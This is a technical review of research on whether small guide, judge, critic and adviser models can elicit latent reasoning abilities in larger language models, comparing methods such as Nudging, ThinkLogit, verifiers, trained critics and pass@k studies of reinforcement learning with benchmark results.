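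A small guide model can draw out abilities that a base model already has, although examples in the prompt can achieve much of the same effect. The clearest case is a puzzle in which the model has to join the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% and its 2B guide 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the tuned 27B model's 82.0%. The guide could hardly have supplied an ability that it lacked, and the base model did have the ability, since a prompt with examples raised its score to 62.0%. However, the guide's 4.7% may also reflect a formatting failure. On the same puzzle, the tuned Llama-3-70B model scored 2.7% because it wrote the letters in capitals, and ignoring capitalization raised its score to 94%.

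### Does a larger guide help?

Fei and colleagues tested claim 2 with Gemma-2 models on GSM8K and two sets of general questions, enlarging either the guide or the base model while holding the other fixed. Larger guides barely improved results, while larger base models improved them a great deal. The researchers conclude that a small tuned model is enough as a guide and that core abilities come from pretraining.

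Their experiments with guides from other families complicate this conclusion. With Gemma-2-27B as the upstream model throughout, GSM8K scores varied widely:

| Guide for Gemma-2-27B | Guide alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, instruction-tuned | 14.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 25.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 63.8% | 74.6% |

The pair with the smallest guide scored best, and the pairs rank in the same order as the guides' own scores. Claim 2 therefore holds if "better" means better at the task, but not if it means larger. Making the Gemma-2 guides larger changed little, perhaps because they were already good enough for the few words they had to write. Other differences between the families, such as how they format a solution, could also explain part of the ranking.

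The two weaker guides are also the best counterexamples to claim 3 among these results. Llama-2-7B-chat solves about a quarter of the problems alone and nearly two-thirds when paired with the base model. Yet both pairs scored below the 70.2% that the base model reached with three examples. Whether claim 1 is true of these pairs depends on how the upstream model is prompted when it is tested alone. The well-prompted version is the more useful standard for someone who wants correct answers.

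Llama 3 shows the opposite kind of limit. Its developers designed its later training to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as instruction-following. Nudging the 70B base model with the tuned 8B model gave 68.5% on GSM8K, below the 73.3% that the 8B model scored alone. The pair also did worse than the 8B model on two other sets of arithmetic word problems. According to the Llama 3 report that Fei and colleagues cite, the tuned 8B model scores 51.9% on MATH without examples in the prompt, while the 70B base model scores only 41.4% with them.

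Here the upstream model is the bottleneck. It still writes most of the text, and when it is confident in a poor continuation, the program never calls the guide. The Llama 3 results and the programming tests suggest that claim 3 is most likely to hold when training gave the guide substantial ability that the upstream model does not match even with good prompting. When the guide has mainly learned how to present an answer, pairing it with a stronger base model can easily produce better results than the guide alone.

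Nudging has no clear advantage over proxy-tuning in mathematics. In Fei and colleagues' comparison on 200 GSM8K problems, Nudging scored higher with Llama 2 (47.5% to 42.5%) but lower with Gemma 2 (76.5% to 78.5%, a difference of four problems). Nudging's larger advantage is speed, since proxy-tuning has to run all three of its models for every token.

### Guiding a base model towards longer reasoning

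Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and often check their work and start again. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model could bring out this behaviour in a large one. Their method, ThinkLogit, is proxy-tuning with the offset multiplied by α, which is normally 1. The large model is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. The small model, which acts as the guide, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

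The offset is supposed to raise the probability of words such as "Wait" at points where the base model would otherwise carry on. The most likely text after such a word is a check of the previous step, and the 32B model can use its own knowledge in that check.

| Test | Guide alone | 32B model alone | Pair | 32B model trained on R1's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
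| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 76.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 75.4% |

The scores are averages over eight attempts at each problem. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. Across the six tests, the pair averaged 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5% over the 32B model's 35.0%. The guide averaged 33.1%.

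The science and programming rows are the strongest evidence against claim 3. On these tests, the guide scored 8 to 12 points below the 32B model, yet the pair scored 5 to 6 points above it. If the guide had just imposed its own answers, the score should have fallen. AIME 2025 is weak evidence against the claim. The pair got only one more of the 240 attempts right than the guide did, so the improvement from 8.3% to 19.2% could come entirely from the guide.

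The pair recovered only 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained on about 800,000 of R1's solutions, and 45% of the gap to one trained on a thousand long solutions. The second figure matters more for latent capability, because if a thousand examples can raise the base model's average from 35.0% to 51.7%, much of the ability was probably already present and easy to draw out. The guide achieved less than half of that improvement.

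Zhang and colleagues also improved the guide, using 10,000 pairs of solutions to MATH's training problems. Each pair had one solution from the guide and one from the 32B model, and only one of the two was right. Training the guide to prefer the right one taught it both to fix the larger model's mistakes and to leave its correct work alone. The two models' combined average rose by another point, to 43.5%, but their programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. Claim 2 holds here within mathematics, but the improvement does not carry over to programming, which was not part of the guide's extra training.

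Another test used a guide trained by reinforcement learning on just one mathematics problem, or two according to the paper's earlier version. Training on so few problems cannot have taught the guide much mathematics, so a large gain would be strong evidence of elicitation. The gain was 2.9 points on each AIME set, or seven more correct attempts out of 240. A difference that small could be chance, so the result is consistent with elicitation but does not establish it.

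ThinkLogit also worked with large models from other families. On MATH-500, the Qwen-based guide improved three instruction-tuned models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, one of them by 25.9 points. The guide was built from a model specialised in mathematics, so it may have contributed much of the mathematical skill as well as the tendency to check work.

In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the guidance and found that the pair's score was sensitive to it. On AMC 2023, the 32B model alone scored 57.2%. The pair scored 62.2% at full strength, 36.6% at half strength and 41.9% at one and a half times full strength. For these two models, Claim 1 is therefore false at full strength but true at the other two settings.

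Half-strength guidance still made answers nearly three times as long as the 32B model's own. Inserting "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped made answers far longer still, but accuracy on the same test fell to 49.1%, so the extra length was evidently not what helped. The program also had to leave the first 100 tokens unguided, because guidance from the start led to repetition and a score of 50.9%.

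### When guidance makes answers worse

*To Intervene or Not* gives the broadest evidence for claim 1. It tested Nudging on pairs drawn from nine recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using six tests of mathematics, knowledge and safety. Many pairs did worse than the base model alone, and the outcome was hard to predict. A Llama or Gemma guide could succeed with a base model from its own family or another, but pairs of two Qwen models failed on all six tests. One possible reason is that Qwen's recent base models already answer questions well, so a guide had less room to improve their answers and more chance of making them worse.

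The paper found no significant relation, on any test, between performance and how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. This does not support the explanation that the failures came from models that prefer different words.

The share of tokens that came from the guide was a better predictor of scores. On GSM8K and two of the other tests, pairs with a larger share scored significantly lower, and scores were generally poor when the share exceeded about 20%. The paper's explanation is a chain reaction that starts when the guide supplies a wrong token, such as a plus sign where the solution needs a minus sign. The base model then has to continue from text that makes little sense, which lowers its confidence, so the program uses the guide again.

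A correlation between pairs is not enough to establish this, because a base model that is unsure more often may also be worse at the task. The paper therefore tested a remedy, rejecting all further guidance once its share passed 15%. The table gives GSM8K scores on 100 problems for this cap and for blending, a gentler method.

| Guide and upstream model | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap | Blending |
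|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 25% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 46% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 58% | 67% |

The cap lowered every score. It blocks good and bad suggestions alike, and if frequent guidance results from a poorly matched pair of models, limiting the guidance doesn't fix the mismatch. Guidance also often comes early in an answer, when one guided token among the first five is already 20%, so the cap could block the guide while it is setting up the solution. This may be why the cap lowered the score in the last row by nine points, even though the guide supplied only about 10% of the tokens on average.

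### Weighing the guide by its confidence

Blending keeps Nudging's rule for when to consult the guide, but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of accepting the guide's word outright:

P = α · P_guide + (1 − α) · P_base.

The weight α is the guide's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities. If the base model also gives the guide's top token a high probability, the program adds a tenth of that probability to α. It then picks the token with the highest mixed probability.

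Suppose the base model gives a minus sign a probability of 35% and a plus sign 25%, while the guide gives the plus sign 40% and the minus sign 35%. Nudging would write the plus sign. With blending, α is 0.40/0.75 + 0.025, or about 0.56. The plus sign gets 33% and the minus sign 35%, so blending keeps the base model's choice. But if the guide gives the plus sign 90% and the minus sign 5%, α rises to about 0.75 and the plus sign wins with 73%. Blending therefore filters out the guide's mistakes when the guide is unsure, but not when it is confident.

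The small gains on 100 problems disappeared on the full GSM8K test set, where blending and Nudging had the same scores for all three model pairs tested (29%, 50% and 59%). The 29% score also conflicts with a separate test of the method's settings, in which the same pair scored 12% on the full test set with what appear to be the same default settings. Blending by confidence is a sensible idea, but *To Intervene or Not* gives no good evidence that it improves performance in mathematics.

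*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the guide's uncertainty instead of the base model's. The guide has only 4 million parameters and is used only to accept or reject tokens that the base model proposes. For most tokens, it gave nearly equal probability to accepting and rejecting, but the usual method applies its decision to every token.

The method multiplies two numbers. The first measures how far the guide's probabilities are from an even split between its two options. It is zero when each option gets 50% and about 0.49 when one gets 95%. The second is higher for rare words than for common ones such as "the", on the assumption that rare words carry more of the content. The guide may reject a token only if the product exceeds a threshold based on the scores of recent tokens.

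This rule skipped about half of the guided steps and improved the results. On two sets of general requests, with another model judging the answers, its win rate against constant guidance exceeded its loss rate by 4.9 and 5.6 percentage points on average. The method also beat a version that skipped the same share of tokens at random, by 6.0% to 12.2% on three safety tests, which shows that the choice of tokens helped and not just the reduction in guidance.

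None of these tests measured mathematical ability, and the rule for rare words looks unsuited to it. Zhu and colleagues report that numerals such as "5" receive low scores, so the guide would rarely influence the digits in a calculation. That might protect a strong base model from a guide that cannot calculate, but it would also prevent a capable guide from correcting arithmetic errors.

*To Intervene or Not* tested a related filter on GSM8K, which accepts the guide's token only if the base model also ranks it highly and the guide is more confident than the base model. Scores fell from 66% to 41% when one Gemma model guided another, and from 58% to 45% when one Llama model guided another. These base models apparently needed tokens to which they assigned low probability, as one would expect if the guide helps mainly by changing how they begin and lay out an answer.

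### Scoring tokens instead of suggesting them

Value-guided methods train the add-on to estimate how good the finished answer will be after each candidate token, then raise the probabilities of tokens with high estimates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, found that using these estimates only where the base model is uncertain often worked as well as using them everywhere. With Qwen3 base models, steering as few as 20% of the tokens could match the instruction-tuned versions. The main tests measured safety and helpfulness with a reward model, so they don't show that the steered models match the tuned ones at mathematics. The add-on also had as many parameters as the base model, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a small add-on limits a large model.

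Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, give a theoretical argument for claim 3. They argue that when a small reward model learns to score tokens by spreading one overall score across a whole answer, the large model it guides ends up imitating it and cannot exceed its abilities. Their method instead derives token scores from the large model by comparing its probabilities when it is told to be helpful with those when it is told to be unhelpful.

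Such a ceiling is plausible when the guidance is strong enough to outweigh the upstream model's probabilities. At moderate strength, those probabilities still affect which tokens are chosen, and the experiments with other kinds of guide show that their effect can be large. Llama2-70B, steered by a 7B guide, scored 13.3 points higher on GSM8K than the guide did, and the 1.5B reasoning guide improved Qwen2.5-32B even in subjects where the guide was clearly weaker.

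## Experiments in which a second model only judges or advises

When the add-on is a judge or an adviser, the upstream model writes the whole answer. The add-on only has to recognise a good solution or say what is wrong with a bad one, which can be much easier than producing a good one. For instance, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Such pairs should therefore depend less on the add-on's problem-solving ability than pairs with a corrector, which writes the revision itself.

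A second model that only judges or advises can still fail. A bad judge picks wrong answers over right ones, and bad advice can lead the upstream model to abandon a sound solution. Advice can also bring the second model's own ability into the answer. Choosing one of 64 answers conveys at most six bits of information (2^6 = 64), whereas an adviser can write out a whole solution for the upstream model to copy. Other things being equal, a gain from judging is therefore better evidence of the upstream model's own ability than a gain from advice.

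### Judging finished answers

Researchers have trained models to judge mathematical solutions since at least 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A verifier estimates whether a solution is right. Many recent verifiers are ordinary language models that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. The program running them keeps only the answers they accept.

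In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 instruction-tuned models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Better problem solvers were generally better judges, but the strength of this relation depended on the problem's difficulty. The correlation was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

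The strength of the model that wrote the solutions mattered just as much, because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. According to Zhou and colleagues, weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones stay consistent with an early mistake.

Suppose an upstream model is right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers. Picking at random from the accepted answers raises accuracy to 75% if the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, but only to 53% if it rejects 17%.

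A larger judge did little to solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the upstream model became stronger. Neither judge raised the accuracy of strong upstream models by more than about ten points. Claim 2, that the gain depends on the add-on, therefore holds mainly for weaker upstream models and problems of medium difficulty. In other cases, a small judge does nearly as well as a large one because neither helps much.

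The judges' mistakes on correct answers also weaken the argument that judging takes less ability than solving. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases.

Judges may also share weaknesses with the model they are judging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine tests. To measure how much a judge helped, they compared the accuracy of the answers it accepted with the accuracy of all the answers it judged. Judges helped most with answers from other model families and least with their own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

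When a judge comes from one of the strongest families, some of this advantage may arise simply because models from other families are weaker on average, so their mistakes are easier to spot. But Lu and colleagues found that judges helped less when their solutions resembled the upstream model's, as one would expect if similar models make similar mistakes. A small judge from another family may therefore be more useful than its size suggests.

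Qwen3 gained little from judging its own answers a second time. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because it already checks its work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its outputs and only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Scoring partial solutions

A judge can also evaluate a solution before it is finished. A process reward model scores each step, and the program uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In one common method, beam search, the upstream model might write 16 candidates for the first step. The program keeps the four with the highest scores, and the upstream model writes four continuations of each. The process repeats with these 16 new candidates until the solutions are complete.

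An accurate step scorer, like an accurate token-level guide, can be far more efficient than sampling and judging whole answers. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a step checker that learns from examples can make a weak generator produce correct solutions with high probability.

The scorer also contributes more information. Choosing one of four options at each of ten steps conveys up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one solution in a million. An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about ten bits to specify. A very good scorer could therefore steer an upstream model to a solution it would almost never find alone, as long as that model is reasonably likely to write each step.

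In practice, many scorers are not good enough. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) paired upstream models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with scorers of 1.5 to 72 billion and tested them on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, usually with 4 to 256 samples per problem. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the upstream model, search improved considerably with more samples when the scorer came from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math series. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers, search could do worse than majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no scorer.

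A scorer's size is again a poor guide to its quality. The scorers that failed have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the smallest Skywork scorer has 1.5 billion. One of the 8B scorers favoured short answers and led the search to wrong ones. Developers usually train scorers on one model's solutions, and Liu, Gao and colleagues found that these scorers often misjudge another model's solutions.

On AIME 2024, drawing more samples raised the upstream models' pass@k a great deal but raised the accuracy of the selected answers only moderately. The upstream models produced correct answers that the scorers did not select, so in this experiment the add-on scorers limited accuracy.

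Larger upstream models needed less help with individual steps. For models with 72 billion parameters, scoring only finished answers worked best at every level of difficulty. For models below 7 billion, scoring only finished answers worked best on easy problems, and beam search worked best on harder ones.

In the paper, a 1-billion-parameter model outscored Llama-3.1-405B on MATH-500 with the help of a scorer. The small model wrote every step, so it could evidently produce many solutions that would not appear in a single attempt. The result does not mean that the small model is better at mathematics, because the large model had only one attempt at each problem and the scorers were specialised models, most several times larger than the 1B model.

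A judge's mistakes matter even more when later work builds on the answers it accepts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes systems in which agents prove many lemmas (small results) and use them in later proofs. A weak judge ruins such a run because false lemmas accumulate. Suppose 10% of 1,000 proposed lemmas are true, and the judge accepts 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It accepts 95 true lemmas and 45 false ones. A proof that uses five accepted lemmas, picked at random, has only about a 14% chance of avoiding the false ones. The notes therefore recommend judges that reject as many invalid proofs as possible, subject to a strict limit on how many valid ones they reject.

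### Tree search guided by a small model's preferences

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to guide a search through a larger model's possible answers. The large model proposes short continuations, and the method scores each one by a ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities. Proxy-tuning uses the same ratio to change the large model's token probabilities, whereas W2S-AlignTree uses it to select among the large model's proposals. The search explores more widely where the large model is uncertain, then compares the complete answers and picks one.

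The results provide little evidence about mathematical ability. Ding and colleagues tested the method on writing with a given sentiment, summarising and following instructions, and used separate reward models to score the answers for preference, not correctness. On summaries, Llama3-8B's score rose from 1.89 to 2.19, which the paper describes as a 15.9% improvement. Such percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero, and some scores in the same experiments are negative.

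Even on this measure, a base model guided by the small model did not always outperform the small model alone. In the instruction-following test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.64 by itself. With its guidance, the base model Llama3-8B rose from −0.68 to −0.10, still well below its guide, as expected from claim 3. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.90 to 1.33, further above the guide's score. The two base models are similar in size, so the outcome evidently depends on more than size. One plausible reason for the difference is that Qwen2.5-7B already followed instructions well without guidance.

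### Training a critic by what its criticism achieves

Unlike a judge, a critic explains to the upstream model what to change in a wrong answer. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic less than one two-hundredth the size of GPT-3 and rewarded it when its comments improved GPT-3's revised answers. For summaries and everyday plans, the reward was based on how many words and phrases the revision shared with a reference answer, a rough measure of quality.

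Code allows a stricter reward because programs can be tested. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTRL, which rewards a critic when the program revised after its critique passes the tests. The critic and the upstream model both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but training changes only the critic's weights.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes critiques with access to the test results, and the researchers fine-tune the critic to produce these critiques without that access. In the second, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the upstream model revises the program once for each critique. Training then makes a critique more likely if its revision did better than the group's average, and less likely if it did worse. The finished critic doesn't run any code. It comments on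 the program, suggests improvements and gives a verdict, and the process stops when the verdict is "correct".

Xie and colleagues then paired this critic with GPT-4o, a stronger programming model. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-4o alone solved 20.6% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7.9%. The paper reports fixed and broken answers as shares of all problems. The table converts fixed answers to a share of the wrong answers, and broken answers to a share of the right ones.

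| Critic for GPT-4o | Rounds | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 1 | 20.2% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 5 | 19.5% | 7% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | 1 | 21.0% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o itself | 5 | 20.6% | 4% | 16% |
| Trained with CTRL | 1 | 23.0% | 6% | 12% |
| Trained with CTRL | 5 | 25.5% | 10% | 15% |

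The trained critic helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own criticism did, and GPT-4o with the trained critic scored far above Qwen2.5-Coder's 7.9%. This contradicts claim 3, that a pair cannot beat its add-on. Training also made repeated criticism much less harmful. After five rounds, the untrained critic had led GPT-4o to change nearly a third of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 15% for the trained critic.

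That rate is still high, but it does little harm on CodeContests because GPT-4o gets few answers right there. If an upstream model solved half the problems, one round at the trained critic's rates would lower its score by about three points. The rates vary by task. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming problems where GPT-4o alone solved 77.7%, the trained critic made only 0.5% of right answers wrong. It also fixed just 2% of wrong answers, so the score barely changed.

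Most of the evidence that a weak critic can help a strong model comes from CodeContests, which has 165 test problems. The gains there were four problems after one round and eight problems after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4% in one round, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%.

Xie and colleagues also compared critics of different sizes before any training, this time letting them see test results. When the programmer was a 32B model, a 7B critic made no difference, a 14B critic raised the number of solved problems by 30% and a 32B critic by 50%. This supports claim 2. However, the percentages suggest that the programmer solved only about ten problems without help, in which case the largest gain is about five.

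Another weakness of rewarding only the revision is that the critic remains poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Xi, Huang and colleagues found in *Critique-RL* (2025). A critic rewarded for a correct final answer became too cautious and left many mistakes in place. One rewarded mainly for fixing wrong answers encouraged more changes, including to answers that were already right.

Their remedy is to train judgement first, rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts on the original answers. In the second stage, the critic also earns a reward when the revised answer is right. On MATH, the upstream model, built from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 45.7% alone. A critic trained with CTRL's method gave the right verdict 71.4% of the time and raised the score to 53.9%. The two-stage critic gave the right verdict 85.2% of the time and raised the score to 58.4%. A critic that called every answer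 wrong would have been right 54.3% of the time.

Both critics started from the same base model, so the difference between them supports claim 2 and shows that an add-on can improve without becoming larger. It is less clear how well the result applies to an unmodified upstream model, because Xi and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on worked solutions and on 12,000 examples of revising an answer, then kept it fixed while training the critic.

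### Advice tailored to each task

An adviser can also help before the upstream model starts work. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write advice for closed ones, a method they call Advisor Models. The adviser reads the task and writes guidance, which is added to the closed model's prompt. The score of the closed model's answer is the adviser's reward. In one variant, the closed model attempts the task first and the adviser comments on that attempt.

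To save money, Asawa and colleagues trained each adviser with a cheap closed model and then attached it to a stronger one. For each task, the table lists the model used in training first.

| Task | Upstream model | Alone | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating taxes, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Calculating taxes, accuracy | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translating from Kalamang, similarity to reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
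| Translating from Kalamang, similarity to reference | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Fixing software, average steps taken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Fixing software, average steps taken | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The tax result is the best evidence here that advice can improve a strong model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 already had the complete filing instructions in its prompt, so missing rules do not explain the gain. A second attempt alone does not explain it either, at least for GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy fell to 52.0% with an untrained adviser. But the test had only 25 cases, all from the easiest level, and GPT-5.2's gain equals four to five cases.

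The translation task probably depends more on missing knowledge. Kalamang has very little written material, and the adviser could learn about the language from 200 training examples. Its advice helped GPT-4o mini a great deal but added little to GPT-5, which already translated better without help than GPT-4o mini did with it. In the software tasks, advice reduced the number of steps, by 17% for Gemini 3 Pro, without lowering the share of problems solved. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 24.6%, which matches the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

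Advisers did best when the upstream model could not have known what the user wanted. In one test, each user had a preferred review length, between 10 and 1,000 words, that the prompt did not mention. The adviser learned these preferences from the rewards, and GPT-4o mini's average score reached 0.94 out of 1. With advisers trained for three such tasks, GPT-5's scores rose from 40–60% to at least 85%. These gains came from information that the upstream model lacked. GPT-5 could presumably have written reviews of the right length without an adviser if the prompt had specified the length.

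A 7-billion-parameter adviser trained on MATH-500 problems did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance in mathematics. Asawa and colleagues conclude that there was nothing left for the adviser to teach. Useful advice may also have existed, but the adviser may have been too small to find it.

Advice can recover much of the gain from retraining. On the Kalamang task, direct reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while advice from a 3B model raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain. Some of the improvement from advice may come from knowledge of Kalamang that the adviser learned in training, so the 70% figure does not measure how much ability was latent in the larger model.

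### Advisers trained on another model's failures

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, October 2026) proposed a way to train advisers without reinforcement learning. A strong model first analyzes the upstream model's failures on training tasks and turns them into a fixed list of strategies and specific fixes. The upstream model then tries every strategy on every training task. A teacher, given these attempts and the correct answers, selects the advice that would have helped most, and a small model learns to predict that advice from the task alone. Because the advice comes largely from the fixed, general list, the teacher cannot simply pass on the answers.

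The main test used 220 financial research questions and a research agent built by Koyluoglu's own company, Samaya. An 8-billion-parameter adviser raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's more expensive high-effort setting reached 56.0%. In a separate experiment with the teacher's own advice, removing the specific fixes, such as reminders to cover every named company in equal depth, eliminated the whole gain. Koyluoglu describes these fixes as know-how about the task rather than general ability.

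The right advice was harder to predict when it was not clear from the task. In a test of writing database queries, the adviser raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 40.0% to 43.1%. Choosing the best of nine strategies for each question after seeing the results would have added 20.1 points, but the gain fell to 11.3 points when the upstream model tried those winning strategies again. Much of the apparent gain was therefore luck, and researchers who pick the best of several attempts can easily overestimate how much good advice would help.

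A shopping test gives much clearer evidence of latent capability. Qwen3-4B had to find and buy a product on a simulated website, and it often chose the right item but missed a required option such as the size. A general reminder to select every option did not help. Advice that named the exact buttons, such as "xx-large", raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and the full advice raised it to 23.2%. The option names were already in the instructions, and a simple text-matching rule could extract them every time. Since that rule could not do the rest of the shopping task, most of the improvement must have come from abilities that Qwen3-4B already had.

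## Experiments that draw many samples from the base model

In these experiments, a base model attempts each problem hundreds of times without help from a second model. Every correct solution is therefore the base model's own, so the experiments measure the ability that an add-on could draw out. Most of them compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. RLVR clearly raises single-attempt scores, but researchers disagree about whether it also teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

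### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR on GSM8K and MATH. They used six mathematics tests and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RLVR models scored higher at pass@1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at pass@128. Results were similar on programming and visual problems, although most of those experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

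In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it throughout training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
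| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Later steps added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on the 821 Omni-MATH test problems by more than four points. The base model's advantage at large k therefore depends partly on how long training runs. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly outscored the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test.

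In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model was still 4.6 points ahead at k = 128, but at k = 256 the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

Two models with equal scores could have solved different problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems each 7B model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a similar list of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had not.

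Unlike the models trained with ordinary RLVR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model across the whole range of k. This suggests that pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it, and that ordinary RLVR added little.

### Lucky answers

A large k also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer by luck. Random guesses between 0 and 999, the range of AIME answers, would include the correct answer to a given problem 23% of the time in 256 tries and 64% of the time in 1,024. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely could therefore look more capable than it is.

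Yue and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. First, they point to the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Second, they read solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without working them out. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had a valid solution. The trained model did no better, with valid reasoning for four problems out of six.

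These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but the AIME sample is tiny and the label "valid" can be applied loosely. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as correct. One of them, chosen by hand from 2,048 samples, is for a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts in the same response, the model sets up the right equation. It then writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The two errors happen to cancel, so the model still reaches the correct answer, 73.

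Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high average probability per token, as one would expect if training had mainly favoured solutions the base model already produced often. They measured this on only two AIME problems, so this result adds little to the comparison of solved problems.

### Can reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The usual RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain why training might not reach new problems. It draws a group of attempts at each problem, gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes

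advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

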